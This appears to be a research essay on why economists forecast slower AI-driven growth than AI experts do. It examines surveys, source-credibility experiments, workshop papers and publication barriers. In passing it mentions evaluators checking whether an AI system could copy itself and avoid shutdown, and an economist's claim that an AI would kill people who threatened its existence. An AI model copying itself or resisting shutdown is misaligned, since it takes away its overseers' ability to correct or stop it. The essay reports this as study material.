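Capital investment may explain part of the difference. Economists and AI experts give the same median forecast for TFP growth in the late 2040s, 2.5 percent a year if progress is rapid. But AI experts expect labor productivity to grow by 5 percent a year, while economists expect 4 percent. This suggests that AI experts expect much more investment per worker, which would make sense if they think of AI as a supply of workers that money can buy. However, medians of separate questions don't have to be consistent with each other, and only about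 40 AI experts answered these two questions.

The economists and other respondents whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth tended to expect breakthroughs in science and technology that would outweigh demographic and political problems. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure in such a world, for instance because it isn't clear whether it would include economic activity in space.

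### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) says of the range of published forecasts that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He attributes the range mainly to different views about how fast AI's abilities will improve, and less to differences over AI's current economic effects, how quickly firms will adopt it, or how easily it can replace human services. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* instead attributes the gap largely to economists' belief in bottlenecks.

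The survey allows a direct test because respondents gave both a probability for each scenario and a growth forecast under it. Each entry in the table below is the average growth forecast for 2045–2049 that results from combining one group's probabilities with either its own growth forecasts or the other group's.

| | With economists' probabilities | With AI experts' probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
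| Economists' growth forecasts | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| AI experts' growth forecasts | 3.6% | 3.7% |

Economists' average forecast would hardly change if they adopted the AI experts' beliefs about AI progress, but it would rise by about one percentage point if they adopted the experts' beliefs about growth in each scenario. These averages of medians are only approximate. When the researchers asked AI experts for an overall forecast, the median was 3.0 percent. Cunningham's explanation appears to be wrong for the people in this survey.

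The scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not in 2045. Two people may therefore give very different growth forecasts for the same scenario because one thinks rapid AI progress will continue after 2030 and the other thinks it will stall. The forecasts for the late 2020s avoid this problem. In the rapid scenario, the gap between AI experts and economists for that period is only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

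### How the variance decomposition works

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also rejects Cunningham's explanation, but does so by comparing economists with one another. The researchers combined all the economists' forecasts into one distribution. Each forecast from this distribution can be treated as the result of three random draws, first of a scenario, then of an economist, and finally of a growth rate from that economist's range for that scenario. The variance of the forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are, then splits into four parts.

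| Source of variance in growth forecasts for 2025–2029 | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Each economist is uncertain about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists disagree about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist is uncertain which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists disagree about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from individual uncertainty, since a typical economist's range of plausible growth rates is much wider than the differences between economists. Disagreement accounts for only 16.4 percent of the total, and nearly all of it is about growth within a given scenario. The researchers conclude that economists' disagreement about growth comes mainly from different views of AI's economic effects and hardly at all from different views of AI progress.

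The result is similar for the late 2040s, where the two kinds of disagreement account for 19.4 and 0.3 percent. Adding the AI experts to the economists raises the first figure to 26.3 percent and leaves the second unchanged. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability forecast only slightly higher growth than the rest.

But economists disagree a lot about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability below 7 percent, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. For the slow scenario, a quarter gave a probability below 17 percent, and another quarter gave 60 percent or more. It seems odd that this much disagreement could account for just 0.3 percent of the variance.

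The explanation is in how the method calculates that share:

variance from disagreement about scenarios = (variance of the probabilities) × (difference in growth between scenarios)²

The published results imply that economists expect growth to be about 1 percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the other two. Their probabilities for the rapid scenario have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, or 0.08. Squaring both numbers and multiplying the results gives about 0.007, or 0.3 percent of the total variance of 2.2.

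Forecasters' disagreement about the likelihood of rapid AI progress hardly affects their growth forecasts if they expect such progress to add little to growth. If one forecaster gives rapid progress a 10 percent probability and another gives it 40 percent, their overall growth forecasts differ by 0.3 percentage points when rapid progress adds 1 point to growth, and by 6 points when it adds 20.

The same applies to the survey. If the economists kept their probabilities but expected rapid progress to add 20 points to growth instead of 1, disagreement about AI would make up almost 90 percent of all disagreement instead of 2 percent. It would matter as much as disagreement about growth within each scenario if they expected rapid progress to add about 7 points. These calculations hold disagreement within scenarios constant, which favors Cunningham, because people who expect huge effects would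 probably also disagree more about their size.

An example in the paper's appendix illustrates this with two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and expects it to add 3.6 percentage points to growth, while the other gives it a 40 percent chance and expects it to add 6 points. Disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement about growth within the scenarios accounts for only 3 percent.

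The decomposition correctly describes these economists, but it doesn't explain the wider gap. Its result depends on the fact that most of them expect even very capable AI to add only about a percentage point to growth. Variance measures differences between people, so a belief that everyone shares contributes nothing to it. Yet this shared belief is the main thing that separates the surveyed economists from Korinek and Amodei.

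Cunningham compared published forecasts, and some of the most extreme ones, such as Acemoglu's and Korinek and Suh's, do assume very different kinds of AI. His explanation may be right for those two, but it doesn't explain the forecasts of economists in general. When the survey researchers asked economists to assume AI that surpasses people at most tasks, their median forecast rose only to 3.5 percent.

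### Choices that affect the decomposition

The decomposition may count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. The researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios because they had asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for growth overall. Two economists who disagree about whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore appear to disagree about economics. This probably matters little, because economists' median forecasts for the two scenarios in the late 2020s are close, at 2.0 and 2.6 percent. I estimate that a difference this small would move only about 1 percent of the total variance from one category to the other, though that is still several times the original 0.3 percent.

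Respondents may also have interpreted the rapid scenario differently. The researchers acknowledge this but think it had a limited effect because the written explanations followed a consistent pattern. Respondents who departed from the scenario usually assumed faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics.

But if many respondents quietly assumed that robots would lag behind, their forecasts would all be lower, and the decomposition wouldn't detect it. The effect could be large if physical labor is a bottleneck. An economist who forecasts 3.5 percent growth in the "rapid" scenario may do so partly because they doubt that the scenario's robots will exist. Asking separately about cognitive and physical abilities would show how common this is.

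The researchers also capped growth forecasts at 10 percent when they pooled them, to keep a few extreme answers from dominating the variance. This is a sensible way to study typical opinion, but it treats a forecast of 30 percent the same as a forecast of 10 percent. Some experts forecast growth well above the cap, so the decomposition understates disagreement about explosive growth, the possibility that matters most to people who expect it.

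The researchers also excluded respondents whose answers were mathematically inconsistent. Answers were inconsistent if someone gave the rapid scenario a high probability and a wide range of outcomes but gave a narrow range for growth overall. For growth in the late 2020s, the researchers excluded 7 percent of economists and 22 percent of AI experts for this reason, so the results for economists should be more reliable.

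### Who took part and what they saw

The researchers invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 of them, or 3 percent, completed the survey. The researchers kept the 121 who met the criteria. A much higher share of superforecasters took part, 38 out of 54.

Participation was probably lowest in the AI industry. The researchers prepared more than 2,200 invitations to AI company staff, including some duplicates, and 30 people completed the survey. Engineers at leading laboratories can earn far more than $100 an hour, and those who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years may be less willing to spend eight hours on a questionnaire. If so, the survey understates how much change people in the industry expect. It could also overstate it, since people with unusual views are sometimes the most eager to share them.

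It's also hard to tell which economists were more likely to respond. Those who find AI interesting enough to spend a day on it may expect larger effects than their colleagues do, in which case the profession as a whole is more skeptical than the respondents. Only two of the 69 respondents came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates, so the survey provides little evidence about the views of the profession's most prominent members.

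The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those the researchers had invited. The researchers corrected for this by giving extra weight to experienced economists and to those from underrepresented regions, which lowered the growth forecasts somewhat. Experienced or North American economists therefore seem to expect less growth than the others. That would fit the idea that years in the profession make people more skeptical, but the published comparison doesn't separate experience from geography.

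Anchoring may have affected everyone's forecasts. People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, and the survey prominently displayed historical data. The researchers suggest that this may have kept forecasts too close to past growth. GDP had grown by an average of 2.4 percent a year over the latest five-year period, and the public's median forecast for the late 2020s was also 2.4 percent. Most members of the public have probably never thought about five-year average growth rates, so few would likely have arrived at this number without the chart.

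Anchoring can't fully explain the forecasts, because respondents raised them when asked to assume rapid progress. The public's median for the late 2040s rose from 2.8 to 4.5 percent. But a chart that pulls every group's forecasts toward the same number makes the groups look more alike than they are. Both this survey and the earlier one of growth economists therefore probably understate how much people would disagree if they made forecasts without a chart.

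Showing forecasters past growth is reasonable, since those who don't know it are likely to make worse predictions. But the choice of period can favor one side, since recent American growth looks steady, unlike growth over the longer world record.

### Economists compared with superforecasters

Comparing economists with superforecasters can help test whether economists' training lowers their forecasts. Both groups made forecasts for the same scenarios, and superforecasters have little reason to defend either economics or the AI industry.

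In the rapid scenario, economists' growth forecasts are lower than superforecasters' by 0.4 percentage points for the late 2020s and 0.5 points for the late 2040s. The direction fits the disciplinary explanation, but the samples are too small to establish that the difference is real. For the late 2040s, the 95 percent confidence interval for the median is 3.0 to 4.0 percent for economists, 2.8 to 5.0 percent for superforecasters, and 3.5 to 7.0 percent for AI experts.

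Even if the half-point difference is real, it is small compared with the gap between economists and the leaders of AI companies. The economists' forecast of 3.5 percent is also closer to the superforecasters' 4.0 percent than the AI experts' 5.3 percent is, so one could equally ask what makes AI experts unusual. The public's forecast of 4.5 percent weakens this point somewhat, since it is closer to the AI experts' forecast than to the economists'.

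The written explanations also count against the idea that gradualism is peculiar to economists. Superforecasters relied on historical growth trends more than any other group and gave them as their main reason. They may reach gradualist conclusions without training in economics because they start from a reference class. But many have presumably read economists' forecasts, in which case their agreement is not fully independent.

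Economists agree with one another about the rapid scenario more closely than the other groups do. For the late 2040s, the middle half of their forecasts runs from 3.0 to 4.5 percent, compared with 2.6 to 5.0 for superforecasters and 3.1 to 10.0 for AI experts. This agreement could come from shared training or from knowing the same evidence. Individual economists are still far from certain. Their median 80 percent interval for the same period runs from 1 to 7 percent, the same width as the superforecasters'.

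The survey is also a weak test of whether economists privately expect more growth than they are willing to publish. It quotes respondents anonymously, so economists who worried about looking credulous had less reason to understate their forecasts. Their overall growth forecast for the late 2020s is half a point higher than their forecast for slow AI progress, so the contribution they expect from AI is well inside the published range of 0.1 to 1.5 points. If many of them were hiding much higher expectations, the survey should have shown some sign of it.

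A cheap experiment could help separate the effects of anchoring from those of training. Researchers could show some economists and superforecasters data on growth since 1980, show others data since 1500, and show a third group no data. If anchoring explains the agreement between economists and superforecasters, their forecasts should differ more in the group without data. If economists have learned to distrust the longer record, seeing the data since 1500 should raise their forecasts less than it raises the superforecasters'.

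## Studies of how economists judge claims and their sources

An economist who dismisses an AI company's growth forecast may be reacting to the forecast or to the company. Unlike a survey, an experiment can separate the two by attributing the same claim to different sources. Javdani and Chang (2023) did this in *Who said or what said?* with 2,425 economists in 19 countries, though the claims were not about AI. About 92 percent of the participants were academics with a PhD in economics.

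Between October 2017 and April 2018, participants rated 15 statements on topics such as globalization, intellectual property and economic method, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Everyone saw the same statements, but the researchers randomly attributed each one to a mainstream economist or someone less mainstream, such as a Marxist economist or a scholar from another field. Some participants saw no names.

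When a claim was attributed to a mainstream name, participants' average agreement was about 3.6. Attributing it to a less mainstream name lowered the average by 0.26 points, equivalent to about one participant in four choosing an answer one step lower. Leaving out the name lowered it by 0.41 points. Yet 82 percent of participants said that one should reject a claim only on its substance.

The effect varied a lot between groups. The table gives the drop in agreement as a percentage of a standard deviation (about 1.2 points on the five-point scale).

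| Economists | Less mainstream name | No name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 22 | 35 |
| Men | 24 | 34 |
| Women | 14 | 35 |
| Politically far left | 5 | 33 |
| Politically far right | 36 | 39 |
| Macroeconomists | 33 | 20 |
| Development, innovation and technological change | 15 | 50 |

The two fields at the bottom of the table are the closest to research on AI and growth, but they reacted very differently. Macroeconomists were the only group that marked down claims with a less mainstream name significantly more than claims with no name. Economists who study development and innovation reacted less to less mainstream names, but they reacted more than any other group when a claim had no name.

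The drop for a less mainstream name also varied by country. It was 21 percent of a standard deviation in the United States and 44 percent in Ireland, with no measurable effect in Austria or Brazil. It was larger for people who had majored in economics as undergraduates (25 percent) than for those who had studied mathematics or computer science and engineering (about 15 percent). Training could explain this, but so could differences between the students who choose each subject.

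Three of the less mainstream sources in the experiment were not economists, which makes them its closest comparison to AI researchers. Economists agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to the philosopher Michael Sandel instead of the economist Amartya Sen, or to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer instead of Richard Thaler. Agreement didn't fall when Sigmund Freud replaced Friedrich Hayek. So economists sometimes agree less with a statement when its source is from another field, but not always.

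The experiment had no comparison group from another profession, so it can't show that economists are unusually sensitive to names. Javdani and Chang cite an experiment in which ordinary citizens were more skeptical of research findings that challenged their beliefs.

### When a source's reputation is evidence

People who can't check a claim have good reason to care who made it. Suppose an economist gives explosive growth a 5 percent chance, then reads an academic's prediction that it will happen. If the economist thinks the academic is four times as likely to make that prediction when it is true as when it is false, Bayes' rule raises the probability to about 17 percent. If the same prediction comes from a company that would make it whether or not it was true, the economist should stay at 5 percent.

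Javdani and Chang answer this objection with the political results. Economists on the far right marked down the less mainstream authors several times more than economists on the far left did, and most of those authors stood to the left of the mainstream ones. If the less mainstream authors were simply less reliable, economists of every political view should have marked them down by about the same amount.

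This shows that economists disagree about who is reliable, and that the disagreement follows politics. It doesn't quite show that they reason badly, because someone who thinks left-wing economists are usually wrong is being consistent in believing them less. In the working-paper version, Javdani and Chang (2019) also reported that changing or removing names affected experts on a topic about as much as non-experts. This result is harder to justify in this way, because if participants were using names as a substitute for knowledge, the experts should have needed them less.

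The larger drop for missing names is difficult to interpret. The researchers told this group that they had withheld the sources so that participants would judge only the content, which may have made participants more critical. Taken at face value, though, the result means that economists gave less mainstream sources some credit, since the drop was smaller when such a source was named than when no source was.

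An effect of this size would explain only a small part of the disagreement about AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists' forecasts for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress have an implied standard deviation of roughly 1.1 percentage points. A shift of 22 percent of a standard deviation would change those forecasts by about a quarter of a point, while the gap between economists and AI experts was 1.8 points. This conversion from agreement to forecasts is crude, and a career spent discounting certain sources could have a larger effect than one name on one statement.

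### Agreement on the Chicago panel

Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, give a more favorable account of the profession. They analyzed a panel of about 40 economists from seven leading American departments, whom the University of Chicago's business school regularly asks about economic policy. Across 80 questions, only 6 percent of answers opposed the panel's consensus, and 32 questions drew no opposing answers. Opposition and uncertainty were much rarer on questions with a large academic literature, as one would expect if economists' opinions follow the evidence.

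Their definition of consensus is generous. Fifty-four percent of the panel disagreed that the Federal Reserve's new policies would add at least 1 percent to GDP growth in 2012, and 41 percent were uncertain. They count this as consensus because no panelist agreed with the statement. By a stricter measure, 30 percent of answers across all questions differed from the most common answer to the same question.

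Gordon and Dahl also looked for rival schools of thought and found almost no sign of them. Panelists who had earned their doctorates at the same university, or who worked in the same department, were no more likely to agree with each other. Confidence did differ by doctoral university, with Chicago graduates rating theirs 1.5 points higher on a ten-point scale than otherwise similar Berkeley graduates.

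Later researchers have disputed the absence of camps. According to Javdani and Chang, van Gunten and colleagues reanalyzed the Chicago panel's answers in 2016 and found a consistent ideological dimension related to party, department and social ties. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) predicted some economists' political behavior from phrases in their academic articles. Economists can agree on most questions and still divide politically on the rest. The choice of questions probably also explains part of the difference between the panel's results and Javdani and Chang's. The panel mostly judged short, clear statements, whereas Javdani and Chang deliberately chose dense and debatable ones, which leave more room for the source's name to influence judgments.

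The panel was most divided over whether a new technology, fracking, would significantly increase the growth of American exports. The panelists split almost evenly between agreeing, disagreeing and being uncertain. Gordon and Dahl attribute such splits to a lack of research, which leaves people to rely on their prior beliefs.

Research on AI's effect on growth is also thin, which would suggest at least as much disagreement among economists, but *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* found that they agreed more closely about the effects of rapid AI progress than the other groups did. They may see this as a question about growth in general, which has an enormous literature. Or they may share a default view that they fall back on when there is little evidence, as the identity explanation predicts. The Chicago panel's answers can't show which explanation is right, because a default shared by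 all economists would not divide them into camps.

### Insularity and hierarchy

Fourcade, Ollion and Algan (2015), in *The Superiority of Economists*, write that economists rank their field at or near the top of the social sciences. In an earlier survey by David Colander, 77 percent of graduate students in elite American economics programs agreed that economics is the most scientific social science. Using citation data, Fourcade and colleagues find that economics is relatively insular, with economists drawing mostly on work from their own field. They also write that people at the top of a steep hierarchy manage the discipline tightly, and that economists are unusually confident in what economics can do.

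Crooked Timber's *Economists aren't superior just because* (2014), a commentary on their article, compares hiring in economics to a hierarchical kinship system. It also notes that the University of Chicago's *Journal of Political Economy* gave nearly 10 percent of its pages to scholars affiliated with the university. That looks like favoritism, although a department as strong as Chicago's would fill many pages of any leading journal.

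Insularity could lead economists to discount AI researchers' claims unintentionally. AI researchers often publish their forecasts as essays or company reports, so an economist who mainly reads economics journals will learn of them late and secondhand. Many of these forecasts also lack an explicit economic model fitted to data, which economists expect of a serious claim about growth. Hierarchy could add to the delay if junior economists wait for senior ones to treat a subject as respectable. The National Bureau of Economic Research conference on transformative AI fits this pattern, since economists were willing to write about the subject once prominent colleagues asked them to.

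Hierarchy doesn't always produce conformity. Gordon and Dahl found weak signs that younger panelists disagreed with one another more than panelists of different ages did. They suggest that some young economists challenge accepted views because the profession rewards those who do so successfully.

There is also some direct evidence that economists listen to AI researchers about AI. The surveyed economists and AI experts gave rapid progress almost the same probability. Even Acemoglu, whose forecast is very low, takes his estimate of how many tasks AI could affect from a study led by OpenAI researchers. If insularity matters, it probably matters most when AI researchers make claims about growth, which economists have good reason to think they know more about.

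Fourcade and colleagues' evidence is also mostly about how economists relate to other social sciences, and economists who look down on sociology may well admire computer science.

### Whether discussion changes minds

If economists discount AI researchers' views because they have never heard the full arguments, long discussions between the two groups should reduce their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this kind of exercise on a different question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

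In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants argued on an online forum and held regular one-on-one calls in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

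| Group | Median probability at the start | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

In percentage points, the concerned group accounted for almost all of the change. In odds, the changes were more similar, with the skeptics raising theirs by a fifth and the concerned group cutting theirs by a quarter. But the concerned group's final odds were still about 200 times the skeptics'. The discussions may not have caused even this small convergence. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously.

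Both groups could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. They also gave similar odds that by 2100 AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic put the chance at 90 percent and the median concerned participant at 88 percent. But the skeptics gave only a 2 percent chance that economic growth would exceed 15 percent in some year before 2070, while the concerned group gave 43 percent. Part of that difference must be about timing, since the skeptics expected AI to become the main force shaping the future about 400 years later than the concerned group did.

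The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent evaluators that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning whether this had happened would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

For the typical skeptic, the most informative question was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect skeptics' trust in their peers' judgment than pressure to conform, because a change of mind among careful people suggests that they have learned something. If economists think the same way about their colleagues, the profession could be slow to change its view even when every member is reasonable, because each is waiting for the others.

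None of this tests the effect of training in economics, because the researchers did not choose participants by discipline. The skeptics nonetheless tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, much as the superforecasters in the growth survey relied on past trends. Other groups have also resisted persuasion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier tournament, four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters barely changed either side's views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when researchers asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

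A version for growth forecasts would need economists and AI researchers among both the skeptics and the optimists. If disciplinary identity matters, skeptical economists should change their forecasts less than equally skeptical AI researchers who hear the same arguments. The study would also need a control group that makes the same forecasts twice without any discussion, to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of news between the two forecasts.

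### An experiment on AI forecasts

No published study appears to test whether the source of a claim affects economists' AI forecasts. Researchers could do this fairly easily by showing economists the claim that AI will raise American growth to 10 percent a year within 15 years, and attributing it at random to a university economist, an AI laboratory or nobody. Participants would rate the claim and also give their own growth forecast, because a name might change how politely people respond without changing what they expect.

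The study would need about 325 economists per group, or roughly 1,000 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as Javdani and Chang's. That is far more than the 69 who completed the eight-hour survey on AI, but less than half the number Javdani and Chang recruited for a much shorter survey.

Economists could rate the laboratory lower without being prejudiced, because laboratories profit from high expectations. To test for this, researchers could add a second claim, that AI will raise growth by only 0.1 points a year. Economists who worry about the laboratory's financial interest should find it especially believable when it makes this claim, which goes against that interest. Economists who distrust outsiders should rate it lower on both claims. Adding a university computer scientist and an economist employed by a laboratory as sources would help separate the effect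 of a person's field from that of their employer.

Javdani and Chang had to deceive their participants, but this study might not need to. The Anthropic Institute issued Korinek and Jones's 2026 growth scenarios, so researchers could truthfully attribute the same scenario either to academic economists or to an AI company's institute. Some participants might recognize the scenario, which would weaken the test.

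The researchers should run the same experiment on AI researchers, who may trust a laboratory's growth forecast more than an economist's for equally tribal reasons. If the name attached to a forecast made no difference to economists, their training could still matter, but only by making fast growth seem implausible whoever predicts it.

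## What economists report about professional pressure

Tom Cunningham estimates that about half of the papers at the September 2025 workshop of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) discussed existing AI, even though Agrawal and colleagues had asked authors to assume what Dario Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". The phrase refers to millions of AI systems that match or surpass the brightest people in nearly every kind of thinking and work 10 to 100 times faster.

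Cunningham's account of this workshop and another that month lists four reasons participants gave for not writing about transformative AI. Some doubted that AI would improve so fast. Others thought present AI was important enough to study, or found the theory of transformative AI less interesting. Some were afraid of seeming credulous to their colleagues.

Only the fear of seeming credulous is direct evidence of reputational pressure. If every paper were permanently anonymous, economists who doubt fast progress would still doubt it, and those who care about present AI would still study it. Those bored by the theory would still be bored, although they may have learned in graduate school which kinds of theory to enjoy. Only economists who worried about what their colleagues would think would have a reason to choose a different subject.

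The fear of looking credulous may be more common than economists admit, because someone who has it can say instead that progress will be slow. It may also be less common than reported, if participants were guessing at what holds back their colleagues. All four reasons explain what economists choose to study rather than what they forecast, since an economist can write about today's chatbots and still expect 6 percent growth.

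In *Economists, mobilize*, Joel Becker, a former economist who works with Cunningham, says he knows tenured professors in top-ten departments who privately agree with Cunningham's case for urgency. Cunningham argues that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of surpassing people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years, and that economists should treat this as urgently as the Second World War or COVID. Becker urges economists to speak up even if colleagues end up "thinking you're a crank".

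In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists on average gave a 14 percent chance that AI will surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, so the probability in this argument is not a fringe view. If economists are keeping quiet about something, it is probably how urgent they consider the issue.

Becker hopes for a "preference cascade", in which a few people say what they privately think, others discover that they aren't alone, and soon many speak up. That can happen only if many economists are hiding the same view, and accounts from a few acquaintances aren't enough to establish that. Becker and Cunningham also both want more economists to work on AI, so their reports are not independent.

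### What the authors did with the assignment

The workshop papers became an NBER volume, and the editors' summaries of its sixteen chapters allow a rough check of Cunningham's estimate.

| AI that the chapter is mostly about | Subjects | Chapters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI that does most or all cognitive work | Genius-level AI for hire, the organization of firms, wages, meaning outside work, central planning, taxes, extinction | 7 |
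| A range of abilities | Research and development, competition, AI agents (two chapters) | 4 |
| AI that exists or nearly does | Economic statistics, workers' ability to change jobs, personal decisions, scientific methods, the quality of information | 5 |

Several chapters could go in a different row, but the result is consistent with "about half". One chapter in the bottom row estimates that 7.2 million American workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. That estimate is useful for the next few years, but it would matter much less in a world with millions of artificial geniuses, where moving from one office job to another wouldn't help for long.

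Pascual Restrepo's chapter does follow the assumption to its conclusion. In his model, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labor's share of income approaches zero even though people still have some jobs.

Other authors accepted the premise of very capable AI and still expected gradual change. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how bottlenecks limit what AI can do for research. Even with unlimited intelligence, researchers would still have to wait for physical experiments and regulatory approval, and the editors write that bottlenecks of this kind recur throughout the volume. These authors discuss superintelligence openly, so fear of the subject is unlikely to explain their caution, which comes from their models.

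A third approach was to keep the part of the world that economic theory describes well. The slides for *The Coasean Singularity?* (Horton, Shahidi and colleagues, 2025) assume that people will still have wants after transformative AI arrives and will use markets to satisfy some of them. The rest is a fairly standard analysis of transaction costs, the effort of finding, comparing and negotiating over things to buy. Much of that effort is labor, so AI makes it cheaper. This approach is a sensible way to get a tractable model, but it rules out some of the strangest possibilities.

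Fear for one's reputation doesn't explain some of these choices well. Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate, cowrote one of the chapters in the bottom row, about how AI could weaken people's incentives to produce original information. It's hard to believe he chose this subject to protect his career. Nor does anyone seem to have objected to large claims as such. Hadfield and Koh devote much of their chapter to recent developments in AI agents, yet Bryan (2025), in a published comment on it, *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, calls the potential economic implications of agents "immense".

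### The response to a paper on extinction

Cunningham also reports that the workshop's response to Chad Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025) was muted, which is surprising given the amount of spending at issue. Jones starts from US regulators' value of roughly $10 million for preventing one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of dying is worth $100,000 to each person. If that risk falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works.

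Jones's full model supports spending at least 1 percent of GDP in most cases, even if future generations are given no weight, and its baseline figure is about 16 percent. For the United States, these figures come to about $320 billion and $5 trillion a year.

In *Existential AI risk*, the published comment on the paper, Chevalier (2025) writes that the paper's core takeaway "seems incontrovertible". She then asks whether governments really spend this way, and uses asteroids as a comparison. By her rough estimate, the United States has spent about $3 billion to halve the risk of a devastating impact, which lowers the chance of such a disaster over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. With 340 million Americans at risk, that saves about 4,000 lives on average, at about $750,000 each, a tenth of the value she takes from Jones for the comparison.

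Chevalier doubts that voters and governments will pay, partly because each country can leave the spending to others, but she does not argue that the danger is imaginary.

Gans, another economist at the workshop, remembers a livelier discussion. He writes that "quite a few people" there, most of them from Silicon Valley, saw a good chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and he describes Jones's paper as central to this discussion. Gans disagreed, arguing that an AI would kill people only if they threatened its existence, and that they won't threaten something so valuable to them. Others argued back. His remark about Silicon Valley suggests that people who are worried about AI may be influenced by the people around them too.

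Economists had discussed the paper at an NBER meeting that July, where Danial Lashkari of the New York Fed called it "admirably bold". In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari objects that the risk estimates come from surveys that critics consider slanted, that human extinction may not be equivalent to the sum of individual deaths, and that most proposals for reducing the risk would also slow AI development. He nonetheless urges economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data, presumably because he thought some in his audience were inclined to do so.

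A muted response could therefore mean embarrassment, or it could mean that people agreed with the conclusion and had nothing to add. The written comments fit the second reading better, but people may be more generous in a published comment than in conversation.

### Getting published

Jakub Growiec, a growth economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, gives the clearest account of professional obstacles. He and Klaus Prettner wrote a paper on the economics of "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. Growiec says that conference audiences received it well, but journals rejected it seven times without sending it to reviewers. When a journal did send it out, the reviewers recommended rejection. One complained that the probabilities were "highly subjective" and lacked empirical support.

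Growiec replies that nobody can estimate this probability from past cases, because there are none. He adds that the paper's main argument doesn't depend on any particular number. In most of its scenarios, even a very small chance of extinction justifies spending more to prevent it.

Whether seven rejections without review are unusual depends on how often journals reject papers that way. If they reject half of all papers without review, an ordinary paper has less than a 1 percent chance of seven such rejections in a row. If they reject three-quarters, the chance is 13 percent. These figures assume the rejections were independent, but any real weakness in the paper would have counted against it every time. At least one rejection came from *Futures*, which is not an economics journal. Growiec lists the paper as a 2026 article in *Economic Modelling*, along with a 2024 article on the same risk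 in another journal.

In a forum comment, Growiec writes, "Reviewers hate unfamiliar setups, journal editors prefer to play it safe." He says it is much easier to publish a small change to an established model. His own work replaces the usual division between capital and labor with one between physical work and information processing, so a robot and a factory worker count as the same kind of input.

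Chad Jones's experience supports part of this complaint. A journal of the American Economic Association published an earlier paper of his on AI and extinction in 2024, after it had appeared as an NBER working paper. Jones (2023), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long a society should keep using an AI that raises growth but might kill everyone. In Lashkari's summary, the society should continue as long as

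value of a year of life ÷ consumption per year < g ÷ δ

where g is the growth rate with AI and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent, the right side is 10. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times their yearly consumption, so they should keep using the AI.

The 1 percent in this example is no less subjective than the probabilities in Growiec's paper. But Jones's model is short, and it relies on a quantity that economists have been estimating for decades. Journals may object more to unfamiliar methods than to extreme subjects. Jones is also far better known than Growiec, which would matter if editors trust senior economists to decide which subjects are respectable. Two careers aren't enough to show which explanation is right, or to rule out that editors preferred Jones's paper.

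The demand for data could affect forecasts even if nobody feels any pressure. Growiec points out that empirical studies of AI are out of date by the time they appear. Suppose a study takes two years from data collection to publication. The best score on the *Remote Labor Index* rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about half that time, so the study would describe AI that had failed at almost every freelance project. Economists who base their forecasts on published measurements, as Acemoglu did, will then tend to get low numbers.

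### Economists who blame their training

Some economists attribute their colleagues' skepticism about transformative AI to their training rather than to fear of speaking out. Several discussed this on an online forum where most members take AI risk seriously. They were responding to the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that economics education creates blind spots about advanced AI. One self-described "proud economist" wrote that the economists around him understand the possible consequences of advanced AI less well than random people do. He thinks they are "brainwashed" into assuming that more capital always makes workers more productive.

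In a later discussion, the same economist blamed the profession's pride in having been right about machines and jobs for 200 years. Growiec likewise says economists' mental models typically don't allow for major disruption.

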